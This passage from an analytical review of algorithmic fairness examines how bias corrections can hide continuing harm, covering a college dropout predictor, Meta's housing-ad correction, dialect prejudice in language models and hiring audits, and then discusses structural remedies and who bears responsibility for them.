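Fairness constraints carry different risks in other models. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* (2024) finds that penalising unequal selection can preserve a gap that would otherwise have closed. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (2020) finds that when groups' qualifications show up differently in the data, a constraint can create a gap between groups that would otherwise have become equal. But *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds that not intervening is also risky, because chance can open a gap between groups that start equal and face fair selection. It suggests that more college places could help.

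### How much depends on the assumptions

These results conflict mainly because the models differ in their assumptions about how people become qualified and how rejection affects them. Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected applicant's score stays the same. In their main simulations, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that it falls by 50 points, two thirds of what a repayment adds. In the loan example, each rejection would then lower an applicant's score by two thirds of a point, and the repayment rate above which a loan is better for the applicant than a rejection would fall from 67% to 44%. Lending to low savers who repay half the time would leave them better off on average than rejecting them, so whether equal approvals help or harm group B depends on what the model assumes about rejected applicants.

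None of these papers followed real borrowers after a lender adopted a fairness constraint. The clearest historical case they mention is in education, where Mouzannar and colleagues note that 13% of American men and 8% of women aged 25 or over had a bachelor's degree in 1967, compared with 32% of men and 33% of women in 2015. One reported reason women caught up is Title IX, a 1972 law against sex discrimination in education. The law did not impose parity, but its apparent success suggests that stopping discriminatory acts can sometimes change a group's condition. This may have been easier for women because brothers and sisters usually grow up in the same homes and neighbourhoods, so women did not start with the inherited gap in wealth and schooling that separates groups A and B.

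## How passing a fairness test can hide a continuing disparity

In the lending simulation by Palit and colleagues, the lender met its fairness target while men still received four times as many loans per person as women. Critics call this kind of result a veneer of fairness. The phrase implies both that a system can pass a fairness test while the harm continues and that passing makes people accept the system. Either claim could be true without the other, since people might distrust a misleading test or trust one that measured exactly what mattered.

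### Corrections to a college's early warning system

Many colleges buy software that predicts which new students are likely to drop out, so that advisers can contact them early. The vendor usually controls the model, so a college that finds a disparity can do little except adjust the scores it receives. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six ways of correcting predictions without changing the vendor's model. They used the records of 168,550 first-semester students at a public college in Ontario: half to train a model, a quarter to calibrate it and set up the corrections, and the remaining 42,138 to measure the results.

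The model predicts whether a student will succeed, which the college defines as finishing a programme within the allowed time. If it wrongly predicts that a student will not succeed, an adviser spends scarce time on a student who is doing well. If it wrongly predicts success, a struggling student never appears on an adviser's list. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that make a college's fairness figures look better while these errors stay the same or get worse.

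Their clearest example is Modification with Bias Scores, a method that changes selected predictions to bring the groups' true positive rates within five percentage points of each other. The true positive rate here is the share of successful students who the model predicted would succeed. When the researchers applied the method to gender, it changed 4,842 predictions.

| Share predicted to succeed | Women, before and after | Men, before and after | Gap in points, before and after |
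|---|---|---|---|
| All students | 87.8%, 96.3% | 77.0%, 91.4% | 10.8, 4.9 |
| Successful students | 96.6%, 99.8% | 93.1%, 99.5% | 3.5, 0.3 |
| Struggling students | 56.1%, 83.7% | 40.6%, 73.4% | 15.5, 10.3 |

The correction narrowed the gap between women and men on demographic parity and both parts of equalized odds, so it counts as progress by those measures, but it also made the model miss more struggling students in both groups. The model originally flagged 44 of every 100 struggling women and 59 of every 100 struggling men. After the correction, it flagged 16 and 27. The published rates imply that about 3,400 of the changed predictions were for struggling students, who would no longer hear from an adviser.

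Before the correction, the rates for women and men were already within five points of each other. The gap that exceeded the limit seems to have come from the 42 students in the test records whose gender the college recorded as unknown, since the model correctly predicted success for only 67% of those who succeeded. The method raised this rate to 100% by predicting success far more often, and the share of struggling students it missed in this group rose from 29% to 67%.

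Another method set a separate cut-off for each age group so that the model would predict success for about half of each group. Before the correction, the model predicted success for 79% of students under 25 and about 91% of older students. Afterwards, it did so for between 48% and 50% of every age group, which nearly satisfies demographic parity. But the model recognised only 63.1% of the successful students under 25, down from 93.8%. The college would also have to contact half of its new students. With 15 advisers and 3,000 entrants, each adviser would have about 100 people to see in the first weeks of term.

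McConvey and colleagues conclude that this method equalises harm rather than benefit. That is a little harsh, because the method also missed far fewer struggling students (12% of those under 25, down from 43%), and a college with enough advisers might prefer it. The researchers also chose the 50% target themselves. A target of 80% would have flagged a fifth of each group, within the 8% to 25% they consider realistic. Their example still illustrates a weakness in demographic parity, which a system can satisfy while flagging far more people than anyone can help.

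A third correction made things worse and did not improve the fairness figures. It treated the smaller group as disadvantaged and a prediction of success as favourable. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. All 706 predictions the correction changed were for international students. Their predicted success rate rose to 95.6%, and the share of struggling international students whom the model missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

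A college that checked demographic parity would have seen this gap widen, so the correction backfired, but it didn't hide the gap. The mistake comes from treating a support system like a lending system, because a favourable prediction gets a borrower money but means a struggling student doesn't get a call from an adviser.

McConvey and colleagues could not run the corrections on the vendor's software, so they built their own model from the college's records and treated it as closed. They cannot tell how closely its predictions match the real system's. They also had to adapt several of the methods, and they studied only one college, with no data on race or disability. The college's definition of success groups students who transferred or ran out of money with those who failed, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Even with these limits, the table shows that a gap can shrink while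 both groups are worse off.

### Meta's correction to housing advertisements

Something similar happened with a correction that Meta adopted under a court settlement. When an advertiser buys an ad on Facebook, Meta's software selects which eligible users will see it, partly by predicting who will respond. In June 2022 the US government alleged that this software discriminated in housing ads. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* records that Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to develop the correction, called the Variance Reduction System.

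The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with the share it would be expected to get, based on all the ads that eligible users have recently seen:

Variance = ½ Σ |expected share of group g − actual share of group g|

If men and women should each get half of the views but men get 40% and women 60%, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. The system then raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the settlement required a variance of no more than 10% in 91.7% of ads for gender and in 81% of ads for estimated race.

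In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out that Meta could meet these targets without giving more people a chance to see the ads. The formula counts views instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero. The formula also gives every ad equal weight, however many people see it. Using public data on political ads, they calculate that leaving out the largest 19% of ads would exempt 79% of all views. They do not show that Meta exploited either loophole.

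Researchers tested the system by running 36 pairs of identical ads and labelling one ad in each pair as housing, which switches the correction on. The ads were actually for other things, such as golf and a hair product associated with Black women. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was always above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. But the corrected ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the ad when the correction was on.

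The evidence that the correction improved the balance is partly circular, because Imana and colleagues had to estimate the expected shares from the corrected ads. But other figures support it. The Black share of the hair product's audience fell from between 60% and 65% to about 43%, close to the share for the other corrected ads. The cost figures are uncertain because the two ads in each pair went to separate audiences, so that they would not compete with each other, and rival advertisers may have bid more for one audience than the other.

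In housing, Meta's correction did reduce the disparity it was meant to address. The settlement's targets did not account for the loss of reach, which may have been avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split an ad's budget instead, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

The argument that the system only makes ad delivery look fair is stronger for job and credit ads, to which Meta extended the system voluntarily. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, between 55% and 60% of its audience was Black, closer to the uncorrected result than to the housing result. They tested only this one ad in those categories, on three audiences. But someone who had read that Meta used the same system for job ads would probably have expected the same protection as in housing ads.

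The settlement's outside reviewer, a consulting firm that Meta pays, had little chance of noticing any of this because it recalculated the variance of housing ads from figures Meta supplied, received no information about costs and ran no test ads. The court's oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

### Language models and dialect

Companies train language models not to express racist opinions, and the models often pass tests that mention race directly. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did not mention race, but asked models to make hypothetical decisions about people based only on how they spoke. The models were more likely to give speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs, to convict them of crimes and to sentence them to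 death. When the researchers asked about African Americans openly, the same models expressed much more positive stereotypes. Training with human feedback did not reduce the prejudice against the dialect, and could widen the gap between how the models described African Americans and how they judged speakers of the dialect.

Those models are now old, but later researchers have found similar differences. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after its safety training. When asked whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to things like guilt or a revolver, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before safety training and 8.13% afterwards. In another test, the model had to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word half the time. Llama 3 did so 64.1%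 of the time before safety training and 91.4% afterwards.

Sun and colleagues looked inside a smaller version and found that, after the training, it represented "black" and "white" in the pairing test as colours more than as races. They think this kept the model's safeguards from taking effect. When they replaced the two words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the rate fell to 38.5%. They then trained the smaller model to read "black" and "white" as racial terms, which cut its rate from 97.3% to 42.4%.

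Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by erasing race from a model's activations, whereas Sun and colleagues reduced it by making race more prominent. Each method could be right for its own task, because a résumé still contains qualifications after a developer removes race, while a word-pairing test contains little else for the model to use.

The pairing test's results are weaker evidence of prejudice than they appear. A model that interprets "black" as a colour may pair it with "revolver" because many revolvers are black. Stating in the prompt that the words were colours barely changed the rate, which was 93.6%. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. That standard is sensible for text that people will see, but an association that meets it doesn't show that the model would treat a Black applicant worse.

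In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) asked 19 models to judge people from short texts, including whether they were hireable. When the texts differed only in the person's name, all 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 percentage points. When Törnberg rewrote introductions in African American English, keeping the content the same, all 19 models rated the writers as less hireable, by an average of 30.5 points. An auditor who changed only the names could conclude that the models slightly favour Black applicants.

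Törnberg suggests that developers may have corrected the bias that auditors can most easily detect. The results fit this explanation but cannot confirm it, because they do not show how the companies trained the models. The hiring result for dialect is also based on only 15 pairs of introductions, which Törnberg wrote to include many features of the dialect. Applicants who switch to standard English when they write to employers might avoid most of the penalty.

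Bias against dialects has also appeared in other settings. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports it in judgments of tweets, whether a model rated each tweet alone or compared two versions. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested housing-related judgments and found that the bias extends beyond African American English to Nigerian varieties of English.

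These results support the claim that a system can pass a fairness test while a harm continues, but they give little support to Freeman's side of the larger argument. A model that rates people lower because of their dialect is treating them differently, and the perpetrator perspective already recognises that as discrimination, so someone who holds this perspective could accept all of the evidence and ask for a better audit.

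### Whether passing makes people accept a system

The studies of the college, Meta and the language models measured what the systems did, but not whether favourable results reassured anyone. Keswani and Celis argue that fairness constraints can legitimise a tool such as predictive policing by making it look neutral, but they did not test this claim on people.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021), in *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, found that people are less likely to see bias in an unequal result when an algorithm produced it, because they believe algorithms are more likely than humans to treat everyone equally. Members of stigmatised groups shared this belief. The belief also led people to endorse stereotypes and made them less willing to act against a possibly discriminatory result. Someone who trusts the process will presumably look for the cause of an unequal result in the people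 being judged.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect on blame. Their participants were less likely to hold a company legally liable when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. They also found that companies got less credit when an algorithm, rather than their employees, reduced gender inequality.

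Both teams compared algorithms with people and found that an algorithm can reassure people before anyone has tested it. These findings don't show whether passing a test reassures them. A published audit might increase their trust, or it might reduce it by reminding them that algorithms can discriminate.

Research on diversity programmes comes closer to the effect of a passed test, because it varies whether a company has an official sign of fairness. In *Presumed Fair*, Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013) found that the white people and men they studied thought a company was fairer to minorities or women if it had a diversity programme, even when the company had clearly disadvantaged those groups. The result held across six experiments, which used policies, training and awards as signs of fairness and covered discrimination in promotion, hiring and pay.

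In *It's fair for us*, Brady, Kaiser and colleagues found the same tendency among women. In one experiment, a company's hiring decisions disadvantaged women. Women who learned that the company offered diversity training considered it fairer to women, and were less supportive of a lawsuit over sexism, than women who did not learn this. The diversity award in *Insidious procedures*, by Kirby, Kaiser and Major (2015), is probably the nearest parallel to an audit certificate. They described a company's personnel procedures, some fair and some unfair, and told participants that the company had won either a diversity award or an unrelated award. They concluded that diversity awards legitimise unfair practices.

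A certificate from a bias audit probably has this effect too. But a competent audit reveals something about whom a company hires, while a training course reveals almost nothing, so it is reasonable to trust a company somewhat more after a good audit. The reassurance is misleading only when people believe more than the audit found, for example that a tool with equal selection rates must also choose the best applicants.

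Critics who want to correct such beliefs often recommend explaining the history behind the data. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues tested this in *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025). All 716 participants read about a hiring algorithm that discriminated against Black applicants, and some also read about systemic injustice in past hiring. The researchers separately varied whether participants learned that algorithms pick up the biases in earlier human decisions.

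Participants in every condition thought the algorithm was largely unfair and said they would not trust it to make hiring decisions. Explaining how algorithms learn made almost no difference. Reading about systemic injustice made white participants more critical of the algorithm but made participants from racial minorities more favourable to it, even though the algorithm still discriminated. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of how badly people have behaved may make a machine seem better by comparison. An applicant who expects a prejudiced manager might reasonably prefer a flawed algorithm.

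In the experiment, people who knew about the discrimination mostly rejected the algorithm, which is evidence against a strong version of the claim about acceptance. Those who judged it unfair were also more likely to want it redesigned or banned. A veneer of fairness would have to work by keeping people from learning about the disparity, which none of these experiments tested directly. A researcher could test this by describing the same harmful system to everyone and telling a random half that it had passed a bias audit.

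### Audits of hiring software

Vendors of hiring software use bias audits to reassure employers, though Narayanan doubts that many of the tools work. One tool has applicants play a game and scores them by how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. He sees little connection between such tasks and the skills most jobs need.

A bias audit doesn't show whether a tool works, because even software that chooses arbitrarily can select every group at the same rate. American law gives vendors little reason to check whether their tools work, since an employer whose audit finds no disparity may never have to show that the tool relates to the job. Narayanan thinks even a useless tool with equal selection rates does harm, because applicants have to perform for a machine and guess what it selects for.

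New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to obtain a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. The auditor compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The law sets no minimum score and does not require evidence that a tool predicts job performance. An employer can therefore comply even if the audit finds a large disparity, and a tool that picks applicants at random could score very well.

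Audits can also hide a disparity by combining data from several employers. Suppose a vendor has two clients, each with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At one client the tool selects 400 men and 200 women, and at the other it selects 200 men and 400 women. Together they select 30% of each sex, so the combined audit shows no disparity, although one client selects women at half the rate of men and the other selects men at half the rate of women. This could easily happen when each customer sets up the software for itself, as Workday says its customers do.

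Audits that vendors did not control have a much better record. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS and Obermeyer and colleagues' study of the patient software both brought real disparities to public attention. Imana and colleagues write that, before the settlement, journalists, civil rights auditors and academics had shown that Meta's ad delivery needed to change. Narayanan adds that police in Britain changed a risk assessment tool after concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods.

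Much of the evidence that fairness tests can mislead comes from fairness tests. McConvey and colleagues noticed the missing students because they calculated several error rates for each group, and Törnberg found the penalty for dialect by adding a second experiment to the one with names. These findings are a strong reason to let outsiders choose the data and the measures. The applicants suing Workday could not obtain even the results of the company's own bias tests.

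Critics also worry that modest fixes take away the pressure for larger ones. Narayanan calls fairness corrections to hiring software "a bandage for a bandage", because he thinks the software distracts employers from a broken hiring process. But he concedes that it is unclear whether such corrections make things worse or just fail to help, and that it is hard to test whether they forestall reform. A researcher would need to know what an employer or a city would have done without the small fix. Comparing places that adopted one with places that did not would be unreliable, since a city that requires audits was probably already more interested in reform.

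Meta's history is a small piece of evidence against the worry that a weak fix will prevent a stronger one. Meta settled a case with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019. Imana and colleagues report that outside researchers then tested Meta's tools for finding audiences, including Special Ad Audience, and found that demographic bias persisted despite the settlement's measures. The 2022 settlement required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build the new correction. This fix was stronger than the one in 2019, but Meta's software still determined who saw housing ads.

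## Structural remedies and who must carry them out

Meta's two settlements changed how its software delivered housing ads, but not who could afford a home. Several critics of algorithmic fairness have proposed broader remedies that would change the schools, housing and policing that make groups unequal before a decision, or change what happens to people after it. Anyone who proposes such remedies also has to say who should carry them out, because a bank or a court did not create most of the inequality it deals with and cannot remove it alone.

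### Reforms before and after a decision

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the usual fairness methods examine a decision in isolation, so they miss the inequality that precedes it and the harm that follows. He proposes three steps. A reformer first asks whether the gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, ordinary fairness measures are enough. Otherwise, the reformer looks for upstream changes, which would narrow the gap before anyone makes a decision, and downstream changes, which would reduce the harm to people who get an unfavourable one. The reformer waits until the third step to ask whether an algorithm could help. In college admissions, an upstream reform would give Black and white children equally good schools, and a downstream reform would create more ways to live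 comfortably without a degree.

Green's main example is pretrial detention, in which American courts jail defendants before trial because they seem likely to commit another crime. Many courts consult a risk score such as COMPAS. Green thinks the racial gap in risk comes partly from biased policing and partly from discrimination that has put Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely, so courts would jail a larger share of Black defendants even if the score were perfectly accurate.

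The earlier example of a model applied to two groups of 1,000, with base rates of 50% and 20%, shows what each kind of reform could do. Suppose the outcome is rearrest and the court jails everyone the model flags, which is 500 people in the first group and 200 in the second. With a perfect model, the court would jail the same number from each group, though not all the same people. If better housing and schooling lowered the first group's base rate to 40%, and the model still had the same share of correct flags and missed the same share of cases, it would flag 400 people in that group instead of 500. The group's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 13%, closer to the second group's 5%.

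Downstream, the court could jail only one in ten flagged defendants and offer the others help, such as drug treatment or transport to court. With the original base rates, it would jail 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second, a gap of 30 instead of 300. The false positive rates would still be 20% and 5%, so Green's claim that such reforms escape the conflict between fairness measures is a little too strong. But the court would offer most wrongly flagged people help they did not need instead of jailing them.

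Some evidence supports the downstream reforms. Green cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He also cites Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, who found that detention reduced crime in the short term but increased it later, with no net effect. Algorithms have a smaller role in these reforms. Several states use them to help clear old criminal records, and courts could use risk scores to decide whom to help.

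The method is clearly limited in a courtroom, because a judge can't improve schools before a hearing, and errors in the score matter as much as before for the one flagged defendant in ten who still faces jail. The first step also requires people to agree that a hierarchy exists, and Green acknowledges that defenders of conventional methods tend to deny this even for pretrial detention. He would give disadvantaged communities a significant voice in deciding whether one exists. This would add knowledge that officials lack, but it might not persuade people who deny the hierarchy.

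Better prediction is a serious alternative to these reforms. Narayanan cites a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues in which risk prediction cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime, and could also reduce racial disparities. If courts could come close to this, it would be wrong to leave people in jail while waiting for better housing policy. But Green reports that real courts have not seen the expected increase in releases, largely because of how judges respond to the scores. Narayanan quotes research from Kentucky which found that judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Black and white defendants in the same county benefited about equally, but the difference between counties meant that white defendants benefited more overall, which testing the score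 alone could not have revealed.

### Studying the whole institution

Narayanan wants researchers to study what he calls "algorithmic bureaucracies". These include the officials who set goals, the rules or models that put the goals into practice, the staff who handle individual cases and the people whose cases they decide.

Officials in a traditional bureaucracy often agree on a policy without agreeing on its goals. But someone must state the goal before a predictive model can be built, and if no one with authority does, the developers may choose whichever goal is technically convenient. Narayanan thinks something similar happened with organ transplants, where algorithms came to favour the greatest total benefit over other ideas about who should receive an organ, apparently without much public debate.

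In pretrial detention, this approach raises the question of how dangerous anyone must be before jail is justified, which comparisons between racial groups leave out. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Respondents considered even short periods in jail so harmful that, by their standard, only an extremely high risk of serious crime would justify detention. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose that much risk. If they are right, courts should jail far fewer defendants of every race before trial.

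Narayanan also wants to compare spending on prediction with spending on the service itself. Suppose a city has $1 million for emergency rent grants of $1,000 each. It could spend $200,000 on a predictive model and have 800 grants left, 70% of which would prevent an eviction. Or it could use a simple income rule that costs almost nothing and give about 1,000 grants, 60% of which would prevent an eviction. Researchers who compared only accuracy would recommend the model, even though it would prevent 560 evictions and the rule would prevent about 600.

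Some people are harmed because they cannot appeal automated decisions. In the Netherlands, officials used an automated system to accuse people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Narayanan says that such systems often rely on flawed data and give the accused no way to appeal. He adds that companies and governments resist appeals because handling them requires staff, and saving on staff was a main reason to automate.

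This is mostly a research programme so far, and it has risks. Freedom is hard to price, and Narayanan admits that opponents of regulation have long used cost-benefit analysis because the costs of a rule are often easier to count than its benefits. An office could also become cheaper to run, make more accurate decisions and handle appeals well while the gap between the groups it serves stayed the same.

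### Measuring places as well as people

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, by Tang and colleagues, proposes that fairness researchers measure the conditions around people as well as their race or sex. They define a social determinant as a property of a place, institution or policy whose variation is largely due to social forces. An average over people counts only if the group's boundaries weren't drawn according to the characteristic being averaged. A postcode doesn't qualify because it is only a label, but school funding per pupil in a postcode area does, and a government can raise it.

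Tang and colleagues use census data on African American women in California to illustrate what measures of race and sex miss. The women's median annual income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. Income therefore differed widely within one demographic group, but the data don't show that the areas caused the differences, since women who earn more can afford to live in less deprived areas.

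The medical example is stronger. It uses about 54,000 breast screening records from a healthcare system that applied the same guideline everywhere. On average, white women in the most deprived areas had their first screening more than three years later than white women in the least deprived areas. In a simulation, 10,000 screenings in a poor region led to 1,367 early detections when women's ages at first screening followed the region's existing pattern, and 1,461 when they followed the pattern of a richer region. Comparing women only by race and sex would not have revealed this difference. A hospital that noticed the difference could look for causes such as poor transport, and might send a mobile clinic.

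Tang and colleagues also prove a result about college quotas. In their model, academic preparation depends on whether an applicant comes from a rich or a poor region, and minority applicants more often come from the poor one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applicants for 100 places belong to the minority. If the college reserves 50 places for them instead of a proportional 30, the other 700 applicants compete for the remaining 50. A majority applicant from the poor region may then need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region, who went to better schools.

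This harm becomes more likely as the regions become more equal, which they call a paradox. The result seems to require the college to fill a fixed share of its seats from each region. If the college uses one cut-off per group instead, the minority's cut-off is lower no matter how large the regional gap is. Either way, the example is a good reason to consider where applicants grew up, but a weaker reason to stop considering race. The model leaves out racial discrimination within a region or school, and a college that considered only where applicants grew up would miss it.

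### Algorithmic reparation

In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue that algorithms should direct resources to people whom society has systematically denied them. Reparations usually require an identifiable offender and a victim who can connect the harm to the offence. The paper directly rejects the perpetrator perspective by dropping this requirement, because institutions, language, culture and everyday behaviour all spread the harm and there may be no single offender to make reparations.

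"Algorithmic Reparation" applies its approach to the résumé screener that Amazon abandoned. A reparative version would raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants and might lower scores for signs of white masculinity. It would also adjust for combinations of traits such as race, age and disability. The paper argues that if Amazon couldn't do this, it should not use machine learning to hire. In criminal justice, the same approach would have a court require a higher predicted risk before jailing a Black defendant.

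These examples are close to what the critics object to, since they change the weights or thresholds in a single decision. Johnson (2023), in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, makes this criticism of the hiring proposal and argues that gender equality in technology requires an overhaul of how the industry distributes power and opportunity. Unlike an ordinary fairness correction, a reparative algorithm is meant to do more than make the groups' statistics equal. But nobody has explained how large the boost should be or when it should end.

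In the pretrial example, a higher threshold for the first group could reduce the number of its members in jail from 500 to 200, matching the second group. That is a large gain for 300 people, though some of them would be rearrested and might harm others. Green's downstream reform would jail 50 people from the first group and 20 from the second, which leaves the groups unequal but jails far fewer people from each.

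Davis, Williams and Yang also want archivists to help select training data, and they want affected communities to help design systems. They cite the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group whose audits led several companies to improve facial recognition for dark-skinned women. They expect public resistance and legal obstacles, and American law does restrict corrections that use race. In *The Injustice of Fairness* (2026), Davis and Williams continue the argument at book length and propose replacing fairness with repair as the main aim of algorithmic ethics.

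### Liability and shared responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an account of responsibility for harms that have no single offender. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, applies it to a hypothetical low-paid single mother, Mandy, who lives in a city where a technology company is expanding. The company's well-paid employees push up house prices, and Mandy's landlord evicts her so that he can renovate and charge more. She applies for a loan from a bank whose algorithm, supplied with the company's help, satisfies a fairness measure. The algorithm approves the maximum amount, but she still can't afford the rent and is now in debt.

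On Young's account, structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups at risk of domination or deprivation while giving others more opportunities. Most people involved pursue their own interests within accepted rules. Mandy's landlord may not have broken any law, and the employees who bought houses needed somewhere to live.

To assign liability is to identify who caused a past harm and should answer for it. Young thought this was appropriate for some wrongs but too narrow for structural injustice. She added a forward-looking responsibility: people who take part in a process that produces injustice share a responsibility to change it together, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. How much each should do depends on their power to change the process, privilege within it, interest in changing it and ability to organise with others. The company in Mandy's city has the most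 power. Mandy has a strong interest in change but little power, so her part may be to join a tenants' group that puts pressure on the company and the council.

Kasirzadeh's example is less purely structural than she suggests, because she also names the company's expansion as the key cause. A city could tax or regulate one company without any new theory of responsibility. Young's account is more useful for the landlords, since each follows the market and none could lower rents across the city alone. But it doesn't assign anyone an exact share of the work, and Mandy couldn't sue a landlord for failing to do his part.

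### Amazon's delivery areas

In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to decide which neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery, and said it based these decisions on efficiency and cost. Narayanan reports that journalists found white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. He thinks this disparity probably arose because segregation, unequal incomes and shopping habits shaped the data. He considers the policy unjust because it perpetuated those inequalities, but he doesn't think this settles how much Amazon should have done about them.

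Under a liability standard, Amazon might owe very little because it did not segregate American cities. Ho and Xiang's proposal, under which an institution corrects only the disparity its own past discrimination caused, would probably require almost nothing of Amazon. On Young's account, Amazon has considerable responsibility because it draws the map and profits from it, but her four considerations don't quantify that responsibility.

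Amazon could have added only the neighbourhoods where delivery was slightly too expensive. It could have kept adding neighbourhoods until Black and white residents were equally likely to be covered, or given excluded areas better service than others to make up for shops that never opened there. Narayanan points out that a researcher could write a fairness definition to support almost any answer. He thinks the public should decide, through democratic politics in a broad sense, and that scholars should try to change public opinion instead of deciding among themselves.

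Equal delivery coverage would bring residents faster parcels but leave their neighbourhoods segregated. The strongest demand on Amazon is therefore only that it should not add to a disadvantage when it could avoid doing so at a reasonable cost. Repairing the segregation is mainly a job for governments, which helped to create it and can tax everyone to pay for the work.

### Leaving redistribution to governments

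Some people would go further and make developers responsible only for making each decision fair on its own terms, leaving governments to deal with inequality through taxes, schools and housing. There are strong arguments for this. Voters can remove a government but not a bank's developers. A bank that makes unprofitable loans for the sake of justice may lose business to one that does not. It also helps only those who apply, and may deny loans to people who would otherwise have got them. In the earlier loan example, equal approvals gave loans to 200 of group B's 700 low savers and took them from 200 high savers in group A. A public grant could reach all 700 without taking a loan from anyone.

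Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, describe a modest role for fairness measures that would fit this arrangement. No real system gives everyone exactly what they should have under an ideal theory of justice, but people can use group measures to check whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. Hertweck and colleagues warn that passing this check does not prove that a system is just.

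Critics can reply that the government may never do its part. Narayanan notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States. But its unpopularity is also a reason against asking developers to redistribute quietly, because people may resist when they find out.

Another reply is that developers can't make a decision fair while ignoring the social conditions around it. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021) imagine several mortgage applicants with the same high risk of default. One is a single mother whose career suffered because she could not find childcare. Two others are a couple in a neighbourhood that lenders once refused to serve, with underfunded schools and a polluting road nearby. Another has had no such disadvantages. An accurate model treats them all alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that whether these cases are alike depends partly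 on what caused the risk, so a lender that ignores the causes has made a moral choice. But recognising the difference doesn't make the loans easier to repay, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that changing laws and institutions may often be the better remedy.

The division of labour is most convincing for a small lender in a competitive market. It is less convincing for a company like the one in Mandy's city, which helps create the conditions it might want a government to fix. It fails for pretrial detention, because the state runs the courts and the jails and cannot leave the problem to anyone else.

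### Whether blaming structures excuses people

Focusing on structures could also help wrongdoers avoid blame. If everyone shares responsibility, each company can point to the others. The 23 employers that Kline and colleagues identified as discriminating against Black applicants would presumably rather discuss the history of segregation than their own hiring. Workday already defends itself partly by pointing to how badly older applicants did at employers that had not enabled the challenged features. Enforcement against named offenders has produced results that an appeal to shared responsibility might not have.

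Young's account is compatible with holding people liable, because it treats structural injustice as a separate wrong from the acts of individuals and the policies of powerful institutions. Kasirzadeh adds that people can still deserve blame for ignoring a forward-looking responsibility. A court could therefore punish an employer for rejecting Black applicants because of their names, and a city could also improve the schools those applicants attended.

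A good structural explanation can also give people more specific work to do. Johnson describes an investigation at the University of Southern California into exam-monitoring software that made more errors with dark-skinned students. Mike Ananny, a communications scholar who took part, attributed the failure to several causes: the data and models treated students differently, the software was designed on the assumption that everyone had a quiet room, lecturers trusted its warnings, and the university relied on large classes with few staff. This explanation identifies something for the vendor, the lecturers and the university each to correct, whereas blaming only "society" would have excused them all.

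### Whether algorithms make discrimination easier to detect

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires companies to keep records and allow inspection. An investigator can examine the training data and the stated goal, then change one fact about an applicant and run the model again. A prejudiced manager, by contrast, may give a false reason for a decision or not know the real one. Running a model again is much easier than sending employers thousands of fictitious applications, as Kline and colleagues did. Narayanan, who is much more critical of the fairness field, agrees that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in scattered human decisions.

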